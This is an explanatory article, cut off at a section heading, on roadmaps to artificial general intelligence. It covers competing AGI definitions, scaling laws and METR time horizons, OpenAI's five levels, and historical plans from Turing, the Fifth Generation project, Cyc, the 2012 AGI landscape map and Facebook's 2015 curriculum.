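# Roadmaps to Artificial General Intelligence: Their Stages, Assumptions and Record

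## What a roadmap to general AI contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A roadmap to AGI is a published account of the stages between present systems and AGI, with or without dates. Computer scientists have written such roadmaps since 1950, and in recent years AI companies, forecasters and policy institutes have added their own. These roadmaps include research programmes, rating scales, statistical models and stories set a few years in the future. They differ on what the last stage is and when it will come.

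### Where the finish line lies

The term AGI came into fashion in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but researchers never agreed on what it covers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that they adopted it because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess.

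The best-known definition of general AI is in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is a test of paid work, and it doesn't specify which jobs count, how many of them make up "most", or whether a machine must be able to do physical work such as bricklaying.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the machine with a person instead of an economy, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It measures ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%, using psychologists' tests adapted for machines. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of ability tests. A score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor, GPT-5,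 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

A stricter definition appears in surveys of AI researchers, where the usual phrase is "high-level machine intelligence". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, explain it as machines that outperform humans at every task. One stubborn task is then enough to hold up AGI. (An earlier survey used the same phrase for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, so even the label is no safe guide.)

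A system could do bookkeeping, legal drafting and programming better than the people now paid for them, yet retain nothing from one week to the next except the notes it rereads each time. It would meet OpenAI's definition if enough jobs are like these. It would fail the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues, who call such workarounds "capability contortions". A system that scored 100% on that test might still lack the trade knowledge that most paid work needs, and they state that their score does not predict automation. Their definition is exact, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that it never settles whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted, whereas OpenAI's charter requires autonomy.

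Small differences in wording also matter. Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare the companies' definitions in *Pathways to AGI* and observe that the path depends on whether a machine must match people or exceed them, and whether it must do so at all tasks, most or some. It also depends on whether the machine is compared with the best person at each task, the average person, or someone picked at random. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor", though many readers would think the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

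OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that researchers disagreed widely about whether AGI had arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet first. Researchers disagree partly because breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions, so a system can be superhuman but narrow, as a pocket calculator is.

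### How developers build a present-day model

Many recent roadmaps assume the same method of building AI. Today's models are neural networks, which consist of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers and linked by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Developers find the weights by training the network rather than setting them by hand. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, and a language model's task is to predict the next word of a text. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the average error of the predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular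 task.

Post-training prepares the base model for use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A person may judge the outputs by choosing the better of two answers, or, for mathematics and code, a program may check whether the answer is right. Developers then build a system around the model, as ChatGPT is built around GPT-5, by adding a chat window, web access and filters. Gains used to come largely from bigger pre-training runs. Since early 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from letting the model compute for longer before it answers, so forecasts that count only pre-training computation miss a growing source of gains.

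Compute is the number of arithmetical operations in that calculation. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to describe how loss falls as models, data and compute grow. The simplest form is a power law, L = aC<sup>−b</sup>, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants estimated from past training runs. Doubling C multiplies L by 2<sup>−b</sup>, whatever the starting point. If b is 0.05, for example, each doubling reduces the loss by about 3.4%. But the formula predicts errors in guessing text, so forecasters need a further assumption to predict what a model can do. Much of the disagreement about dates comes from that assumption.

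Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, to measure and compare what models can do. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the best models' scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. The test therefore no longer separates one good model from another, a problem researchers call saturation. High scores can also be misleading, because test questions sometimes appear in the training data.

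An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, with limited human direction. The usual yardstick for agents is the time horizon. The evaluation group METR defines it, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as the length of task at which an agent should succeed at a given rate, usually half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR has people do a set of software tasks against the clock, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form the curve is

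P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, k sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, P is one half. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026 and that newer ones have since overtaken, METR's corrected figure is about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. This does not mean that the model works for 12 hours. It means that on software tasks which would take an expert 12 hours, the model should fail about as often as it succeeds.

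### Five parts and four kinds

A reader who wants to check a roadmap can look for five things in it: a target, stages, an order, inputs and dates.

A roadmap's target needs both a definition of AGI and a decision about what kind of event counts as reaching it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

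A roadmap's stages are useful only if clear milestones mark where they end. A milestone is an observable achievement, and it is clear if two people who disagree about the future of AI would agree on whether it had happened. A stated score on a named benchmark meets this standard, but "human-level reasoning" is too vague.

The order of a roadmap's stages is hard to defend. One stage may come before another because the later stage depends on it, or only because the author expects it sooner. Alongside AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues define Recursive AI, which can conduct all AI research without people, and Replacement AI, which makes human labour economically obsolete. They note that some such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Other authors treat the automation of AI research as the step that leads to AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better AI systems,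 which then do more of the research.

Inputs are the compute, data, algorithms, money and labour expected to move the field from one stage to the next. They are often the easiest part to check early. If a roadmap assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs will grow fourfold a year, a reader can compare that with actual growth after twelve months, long before any predicted date for AGI. A roadmap may give each date as a single year, a median with a range, or a full probability distribution. Many roadmaps give no dates, so they can be wrong about the order of the stages or the design, but not about the timing.

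The parts an author supplies depend a good deal on the kind of document. A research agenda proposes something to build. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published one in 2022, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan, and he proposes a design that learns abstract representations by observation. Two years later, he gave a loose estimate of the time needed, "several years if not a decade".

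In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels for grading AI systems. It consists almost entirely of stages, which run from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" to "Superhuman", and it rates narrow and general systems separately.

A roadmap calculated from inputs has almost no stages, only a threshold and a curve rising towards it. In her 2020 Biological Anchors model, Ajeya Cotra used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to set the threshold, projected when enough compute would be available, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

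A dated scenario describes one course of events in order. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, goes from the AI systems of that spring through rapid gains to the automation of AI research. Dated scenarios are the kind of roadmap most likely to have all five parts, but every added detail makes the whole story less probable, even if each step is plausible.

### Plans, measures and forecasts

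A plan, such as LeCun's paper, sets out an approach to try. A measure, such as the DeepMind levels, shows where systems stand now. A forecast, such as Cotra's model, states what will happen or how likely it is. The distinction matters because each fails differently. A plan fails if people carry it out and it does not work, a measure fails if its readings do not track what it is meant to measure, and a forecast fails if the event does not happen by the predicted date. A scenario such as *AI 2027* is harder to classify, because an account of what could happen becomes a forecast only when someone attaches a probability to it.

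Readers confuse the three partly because the documents look alike. A numbered list of stages may be a work programme, a scale for measuring progress or a prediction. AI companies add to the confusion because one company may write the plan, choose the measure and publish the forecast. Its spending is also a kind of forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn that this evidence can be circular, because the firms investing the most are often those making the boldest claims about dates. The money and the claims then seem to confirm each other even though they come from the same source.

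A measure also becomes a forecast when someone extrapolates from it. The measured time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The forecast that agents will handle week-long projects by the late 2020s depends on that doubling continuing.

### A worked example: OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of five levels. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the bare list, which in substance runs:

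1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which take actions
4. Innovators, which help with invention
5. Organizations, which do the work of a whole organization

| Part | In the bare list |
|---|---|
| Target | Missing: AGI is not one of the levels |
| Stages | Present, but without milestones |
| Order | Implied by the numbers, without reasons |
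| Inputs | Missing |
| Dates | Missing |

Oddly, OpenAI's scale for progress towards AGI doesn't specify which level counts as AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asks whether AGI arrives at Level 5, at Level 4 or at some Level 6 not yet on the list. The answer had financial consequences at the time, because OpenAI's commercial terms with Microsoft excluded AGI and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it.

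The fuller descriptions that PYMNTS relays from the Bloomberg report define the stages somewhat better. Level 2 means solving problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and Level 3 means spending several days acting on a user's behalf. The Level 3 description still lacks a specific task and a required success rate. "Several days" also seems to refer to how long the machine runs, whereas METR's horizon measures how long the work would take a person. A fast agent could finish a week of human work in an afternoon and, on a literal reading, fall short of Level 3.

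The list doesn't explain its order, such as why an AI system must be able to act for days before it can help with an invention. Goldman remarks that the tiers suggest steady progress, though OpenAI could just as well skip one or two.

OpenAI said in a post of 23 July 2024, reproduced in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024), that the levels were meant to "categorize and track AI progress". OpenAI's leaders used them as a measure when they told staff that the company's systems were at Level 1. In the same meeting they said that the systems were "on the cusp" of Level 2, which is a small forecast with no date attached.

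## Plans made before large language models, 1950 to 2016

Before large language models, researchers who planned a route to general AI had to guess the method as well as the timing. Most either wrote knowledge into the machine by hand or tried to build a simple learner and educate it like a child.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of educating a machine goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). The paper is better known for the imitation game, or Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no better than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The last part of the paper discusses how to build a machine that could play the game this well.

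Turing first estimated how much memory a machine would need to play the imitation game. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, and he favoured the low end. He thought most of it held visual impressions and only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, so he would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> digits, at least against a blind man. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10<sup>9</sup>, and he considered 10<sup>7</sup> practicable with the technology of 1950. He saw no need for more speed, because the parts of a computer already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

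The remaining task was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that at this rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That is 3,000 years of work, which at about 330 days a year gives 10<sup>9</sup> digits, the same as his memory figure. He wanted a quicker method than writing out an adult mind by hand.

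Turing proposed programming a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program could be short. He didn't expect anyone to get the program right the first time, so the experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a cure.

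Turing planned to do part of the teaching through rewards and punishments. He noted that if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments. The machine would therefore need other, "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. He had taught a small child machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He was undecided whether to start with something abstract, such as chess, or to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought researchers should try both.

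Turing's date was about 25 years too early. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave questioners five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to adopt a persona. The questioners picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Turing's memory figure, equal to 125 megabytes, also looks low. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up nearly three thousand times as much memory at 16 bits each, though a smaller model might have been enough.

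He did better on method. Developers today do start with a fairly simple program and let training fill in the rest. They also supply most of the information as text and turn to rewards later, which fits his point about how little rewards can convey. But he assumed that the machine would need about as much education as a child. A child takes in something like 100 million words by the age of 13, and a leading language model trains on trillions. (Later plans for brain emulation avoid the education altogether by copying a grown brain.)

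### The Fifth Generation and Cyc

By the 1980s governments and companies were willing to pay for staged plans. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer Project to build computers that worked with knowledge as earlier ones had worked with numbers. The planners hoped, among other things, for machines that understood continuous speech and translated between Japanese and English with 90% accuracy. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them, and hardware in which many processors would do this at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

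*R&D History of the FGCS Project* divides the work of ICOT, the institute that ran the project, into three stages. In the initial stage, its engineers developed machines that drew inferences one at a time. In the intermediate stage, they moved to parallel machines. In the final stage, they wrote software for these machines and looked for ways to use them. The project delivered the hardware it had promised. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models of parallel inference machine, one of them with 512 processors, and calls the system the world's fastest of its kind. The system reached about 150 million logical inferences a second, within the planned range.

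The project stalled at its final stage because its applications remained demonstrations. Ehud Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who attended ICOT's last conference as an evaluator, wrote that the institute had reached its technological goals. But he found that its applications had shown only that logic programming was practical, not that it was superior, and that commercial use had not followed. He partly blamed the short time left for applications, but he put more blame on the artificial setting, because he thought the people who need an application should develop it.

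David Warren blamed the schedule in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. He argued that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, and that ICOT's fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables seemed to have prevented changes of direction. ICOT's own history appears to contradict him, since the managers were to write the detailed plan for each stage only when they knew the results of the previous one. Both accounts can be right, because the managers could revise the next step towards a parallel logic machine but could hardly decide to build something else. By 1992 the computer industry had moved in another direction. That June, the New York Times reported that the government was willing to give the software away to anyone who wanted it, in a story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

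Shapiro and Warren's criticisms, including the shortage of convincing applications, are more believable because both had built their careers on logic programming and wanted ICOT to stay open. Shapiro describes the evaluation workshop as "psychological warfare" by a "Logic Programming Mafia" that wanted MITI to keep ICOT running.

The Japanese announcement had alarmed American companies, and a group of them founded a research consortium in Austin, Texas, in response. There, in 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense. The expert systems of the time, which applied rules supplied by human specialists, often failed in new situations. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, explains that the specialists relied on everyday knowledge without being aware of it, so it never got into the rules. Lenat proposed to write this knowledge down, including facts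 as obvious as that people who have died stay dead. With Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, he set out three stages in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*:

1. People enter a broad base of everyday knowledge by hand, in formal logic.
2. Once the system knows enough to understand text, it learns mostly by reading.
3. When it reaches the limits of what people know, it learns by discovery, through research of its own.

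In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, and he expected reading to take over from hand entry in the mid-1990s. Three decades later, after well over a thousand person-years of work, Cyc had not left the first stage and still depended on people to write and check what went in. It contained tens of millions of rules and assertions, perhaps a hundred times the estimate, though the two counts may not use the same unit.

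The first stage was to end when having the program read took less work than typing in knowledge by hand. A program needs common sense to resolve the ambiguities in an ordinary sentence, and Lenat was betting that enough hand-entered knowledge would supply it. Nobody knew how much was enough, so the team could not tell from the number of rules it had entered whether it was a tenth or nine tenths of the way there. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, wrote programs that proposed new facts from web pages, but people had to review the proposals, so human labour remained the bottleneck.

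Language models later skipped the hand-coding stage and began with reading. In 2023, the year Lenat died, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that such models still need something like Cyc, whose conclusions come with explicit steps that a person can check. This is a reasonable case for including Cyc in a larger system, but it doesn't justify putting hand-coding before reading.

### The first-step fallacy

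ICOT's engineers met their hardware targets and Lenat's team entered more rules every year, so both projects could report steady progress. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI, thought that such progress proved very little. He called the mistake of relying on it the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In the version Mitchell quotes, the fallacy is the claim that all work on machine intelligence so far lies on "a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that even a tiny advance counts as a step towards the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The same thinking led researchers to predict dates confidently. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared in 1960 that machines would be able to do any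 human work within twenty years. Later researchers have tallied this and many other early predictions.

Dreyfus argued that a program's success at one task, such as checkers, shows only that its method works for that task. Anyone who calls the program a stage on the way to general intelligence needs a separate reason to think the same method will handle the problems that come next. In Dreyfus's view, the unexpected obstacle was always common sense.

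Many early researchers hoped that a chess program would teach them how people think. François Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that they learned how to build a chess program, and that this knowledge carried over only to similar board games. A person with general abilities can learn chess, but there is no clear path from playing chess to having general abilities.

The first replies attacked Dreyfus's pessimism. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his view that no one could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was right about ping-pong, as a Google DeepMind robot showed in 2024 by winning 13 of its 29 matches against human players. But this doesn't answer the first-step argument, because Dreyfus could be wrong about what machines would eventually do and still be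 right that the programs of 1968 were not steps toward it.

Large neural networks made a much stronger reply possible, because researchers could now measure the kind of continuum that Dreyfus doubted. As developers added compute and data, the loss fell along a smooth curve, and the models gained abilities that nobody had programmed. Mitchell's own examples support this reply. In 2021 she listed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as systems that people had hailed as steps towards more general AI. Deep Blue and Watson turned out to be more or less dead ends. GPT-3 was an early member of the family that includes today's leading models, which developers built largely by extending the same approach. The enthusiasts were right about GPT-3, and they had better evidence than a single impressive performance.

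Dreyfus still has defenders. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that neural networks escape his objection to hand-written rules, but argues that they capture context only by calculating which words are relevant to which, without caring about any of it. On this view, AI can handle uncertainty, which is a matter of probabilities, but not ambiguity, which requires judgement by someone with something at stake. It is hard to think of an observation that would settle this, so the argument is little help in checking a roadmap. A more modest form of Dreyfus's argument holds up better, which is that a curve fitted to text is evidence about what models will do with text, but much weaker evidence that a robot will be able to pour coffee.

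### The 2012 map of human-level AI

In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to work on a roadmap that the AGI community could share. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the result as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They took their target from Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, who had proposed general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay.

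They had more trouble with the stages. A technology roadmap usually runs in a single line from a known starting point to an agreed result, and they had neither, partly because each research group started from a different design. They decided to draw something more like a highway map, with places marked on a landscape and several possible routes between them.

The landscape has two axes, and both come from child psychology. The vertical axis uses the four stages of Jean Piaget, who studied how an individual child's thinking changes with age:

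- **Sensorimotor (birth to 2 years):** the infant learns to perceive, reach, grasp and walk, and to search for hidden objects.
- **Preoperational (2 to 6):** the child can represent experience in memories, drawings and language, but not in a logically consistent way.
- **Concrete operational (6 to adolescence):** the child can reason about classes, numbers and relations.
- **Formal operational (from adolescence):** the young person can use deductive logic and reason about hypothetical events.

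The horizontal axis uses the ideas of Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised the role of other people and culture in development. It runs from "internalization", in which speaking aloud turns into silent thought, through the "zone of proximal development", which is what a child can do with help but not yet alone, to "tools of intellectual adaptation", such as books and calculators. This order is rather odd, because Adams and colleagues introduce the three as concepts, without the ages that come with Piaget's stages, and give no reason to think that a child finishes with one before starting on the next. Full human-level intelligence lies in the top right-hand corner.

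On this landscape they placed seven scenarios, each of which combines tasks with an environment. (There are only six headings in the paper, but the preschool comes in a virtual and a robot version.)

| Scenario | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many games, including unfamiliar ones, from the picture, sound and score |
| Virtual preschool | Join in block-building, conversation, ball games and drama as a simulated character |
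| Robot preschool | Do the same with a physical body |
| Reading comprehension | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum, picture books included, and pass the children's tests |
| Story and scene comprehension | Retell a written story in another form, such as film, and describe a film in words |
| School learning | Attend a real high-school class as an avatar, learn from the textbook and get on with the other students |
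| Wozniak test | Make coffee in a stranger's house |

The last scenario, making coffee in someone's home, is named after Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever do it. The robot starts at the front door and must knock or ring, explain itself, go in when invited, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues thought that a ten-year-old could manage this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in different kitchens.

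They also listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, reasoning, communication and "actuation", which means moving a body. Each task tests one or more of these areas within a scenario. In one task for the virtual preschool, Ben puts a red ball in the red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to the blue box. The system must say where Sam will think the ball is.

Adams and colleagues decided not to put the areas of competence in order. Researchers in deep learning and developmental robotics often assumed that perception and movement should come before language and inference, while those who worked with logic found it more natural to start with language. Adams and colleagues wanted these camps to collaborate, and any official order would have favoured one over another. For the same reason, a scenario could leave out skills no one had solved yet. In the school scenario,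 the system receives a symbolic description of the classroom, and hidden human helpers may do the seeing and hearing for it.

This was partly diplomacy, but it was also good judgement. However, it doesn't fit well with the map. Each scenario's position depends on the level of child development it requires, so reading the map from the bottom left to the top right still gives an order.

They suggested a rule of thumb for measuring progress by how many areas of competence a system covers. If a system does well on tasks from 25% of the areas, its creators could claim "interesting AGI progress". At 50%, across several scenarios, they could claim "very substantial progress", and at 90% they could say they were "almost there". With 14 areas, these thresholds come to about 4, 7 and 13 areas.

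The rule gives every area the same weight and doesn't define what counts as doing well. Adams and colleagues admit that their list is tentative and that they see no obvious way to turn it into a precise measure. The rule also counts a system as "almost there" if it does well in every area except actuation, a score of 13 out of 14 (93%), although such a system can't make the coffee or do any of the manual jobs in Nilsson's target.

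They also knew that someone could cheat by combining a separate narrow program for each task, which they called the "big switch statement" approach. They advised setting a few dozen related tasks in an environment the developers had not seen, such as an arbitrary preschool. They gave no dates and no estimates of compute or data, so later events can test only the layout of their map.

### A curriculum without a pupil

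Three years later, researchers at Facebook returned to Turing's idea and specified the lessons. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) describes a simulated "kindergarten" for a machine in training, called the Learner. The Teacher, a simple scripted program, sets tasks, gives hints, and hands out rewards of 1 or −1. The Environment is a small text world, like those in old adventure games, with walls, water, and objects such as apples and pears. The Learner receives everything as a stream of bits, so the developers don't build in any knowledge of what it will meet.

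The lessons run roughly as follows:

1. The Learner repeats characters and then words.
2. It learns to send the Environment commands such as "I move", at first by rote.
3. It connects words with their effects. The Teacher now rewards a command only if it works, so walking into a wall earns nothing.
4. It generalises, for instance from apples and pears to objects.
5. It breaks a larger order into steps. To "find an apple", it must keep moving and looking until an apple appears.
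6. It asks the Teacher for directions, which is quicker than searching at random.
7. It learns to read ordinary text, uses the internet and works with people.

The Learner could take the tasks within a level in any order, but it would need the skills from earlier levels to succeed at later ones. Mikolov and colleagues hoped that later tasks would need less coaching because the Learner could combine what it already knew. They proposed to score Learners by the number of new tasks they completed in a fixed time, so a machine that needed a huge number of examples would do badly.

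*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* has no concrete proposal for how to build the Learner. It suggests that the key component would be a long-term memory in which the Learner could store skills and combine them into new ones. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), a review of such roadmaps, also finds that the paper describes a full training environment but lacks concrete suggestions for other critical elements. The paper also misreads Turing. It takes his estimate of sixty programmers working for fifty years as the work needed to build the child machine, and contrasts this with its own plan to start from very elementary skills. Turing's estimate was for programming the adult mind directly, so the paper's plan is closer to his than it suggests.

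In 2017 the team followed the paper with a test platform, which *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) describes. Facebook's *The long game towards understanding dialog* called the basic communication skills this work aimed to develop "a first step towards artificial general intelligence", almost exactly the phrase Dreyfus had warned about.

Developers of language models later went in nearly the opposite direction, starting with text, which was the last lesson in the curriculum. Mikolov and colleagues had rejected training on a fixed set of examples because it favours machines that memorise. They mentioned in passing that a machine that could read could also learn from large amounts of text, which was the approach that later worked.

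Some of what Mikolov and colleagues expected at the end of their roadmap has arrived. As they predicted, people now tell computers in ordinary language what to program. Long-term memory has proved harder. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability they had considered most important.

### The seven scenarios at the end of 2026

Machines met the reading scenario early. Mitchell notes that by 2021 the best systems had beaten human scores on several reading and question-answering tests, though she warned that they could do this through statistical shortcuts. That explanation has become much less plausible as the models have improved. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. Current chatbots can also judge an author's purpose and fairness, which is the task of the curriculum's "text critic". The picture books may be the hardest part, since GPT-5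 scored only four out of ten for visual processing.

AI systems began to do well in school subjects soon after. In 2023 GPT-4 earned the top grade in the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American students take at the end of high school. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI now does mathematics well beyond school level. But the 2012 scenario required the system to learn a subject by starting from a few basic concepts and working through the textbook, whereas a language model has usually been trained on the material before the class begins. Exam results also don't measure the social part of the scenario, in which the other students say how they get on with the system.

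Story and scene comprehension has advanced in two directions, from video to text and from text to video. In February 2024 Google showed its model Gemini 1.5 answering detailed questions about a 44-minute silent film. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo turn written descriptions into video, though the clips they produced in 2025 lasted seconds rather than the length of a story.

Results in video games are more mixed. In 2015 DeepMind's learning program learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, and in 29 of them it reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score. But each game needed a new network trained on about 38 days of play, and the scenario calls for one system that can pick up unfamiliar games. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025 with help from software that read information from the game's memory, which the 2012 rules forbid. DeepMind's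 SIMA 2, announced that November, works from the screen and can follow instructions in games it wasn't trained on, though this is easier than working out how to win.

In the virtual preschool, language models can do the tasks that consist mainly of words. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of problems like the one about Sam and the ball, about as many as six-year-olds. Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that trivial changes, such as making the container transparent, could make an earlier model fail. Building with blocks and throwing balls are not mainly verbal tasks, and in the robot preschool they involve real objects, so they pose the same difficulties as the coffee test.

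Household robots have improved a great deal since 2012. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they did not always succeed. In November a robot running a later model, π*0.6, made espresso drinks for 13 hours after practising the task. The Wozniak test combines these challenges by requiring a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, using an unfamiliar machine and supplies from someone else's cupboards. In January 2026 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher on its own for four minutes. Another company, 1X, had begun taking orders in October 2025 for a $20,000 household robot. Staff could control it remotely for chores it didn't know, which would surely count as help under the 2012 rules.

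None of these demonstrations passes the test. They are also a poor guide to what the best robots could do by December, because the field is moving quickly. Most ten-year-olds could make coffee with a little practice, while hardly any adults could reach gold-medal scores on Olympiad problems. But even if a robot passed the coffee test in the last week of 2026, language models would have reached those scores more than a year earlier.

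Decades earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar observation, which Mitchell quotes. He wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. His explanation was that the senses and muscles evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top. This explains why the coffee test is hard, but it doesn't explain as well why machines could hold conversations so early. In 2021 Mitchell still listed "carrying on a conversation" among the things that people find easy and machines find hardest.

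The supply of data explains both. By 2020 people had put an enormous amount of writing online, including many conversations, but no comparable record existed of what hands do and feel when they open a cupboard. Robotics companies have had to collect much of that record themselves.

Child development is a poor guide to the order of stages. Children learn to grasp before they learn to read, partly because they have hands from birth but can't use a library until years later, whereas a language model starts with a large body of text. A roadmap that copies the child's sequence assumes that the machine will have roughly the child's resources. Both the 2012 map and the 2015 curriculum depended on that assumption more than the researchers seem to have noticed. Adams and colleagues were right not to put the areas of competence in order, but their axes still suggested an incorrect one.

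The early stages may still matter, because a machine that skipped them could have gaps. There is some evidence for this in GPT-5, whose lowest scores included vision and long-term memory, which children begin to develop in infancy. A map based on childhood can therefore be useful as a checklist of what a machine might lack. It is much less useful for judging how close a machine is to general intelligence, because some of the skills a child learns first may be the last a machine acquires.

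## Forecasts built on computing power, 2020 to 2023

Lenat's team could count the rules in Cyc but couldn't tell how many more the system needed. From 2020, developers of language models could predict progress better by training a series of small models, measuring the loss of each, and calculating roughly what the loss would be for a model hundreds of times larger. Forecasters then tried to estimate when general AI would arrive using the same kind of calculation.

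### From small models to large ones

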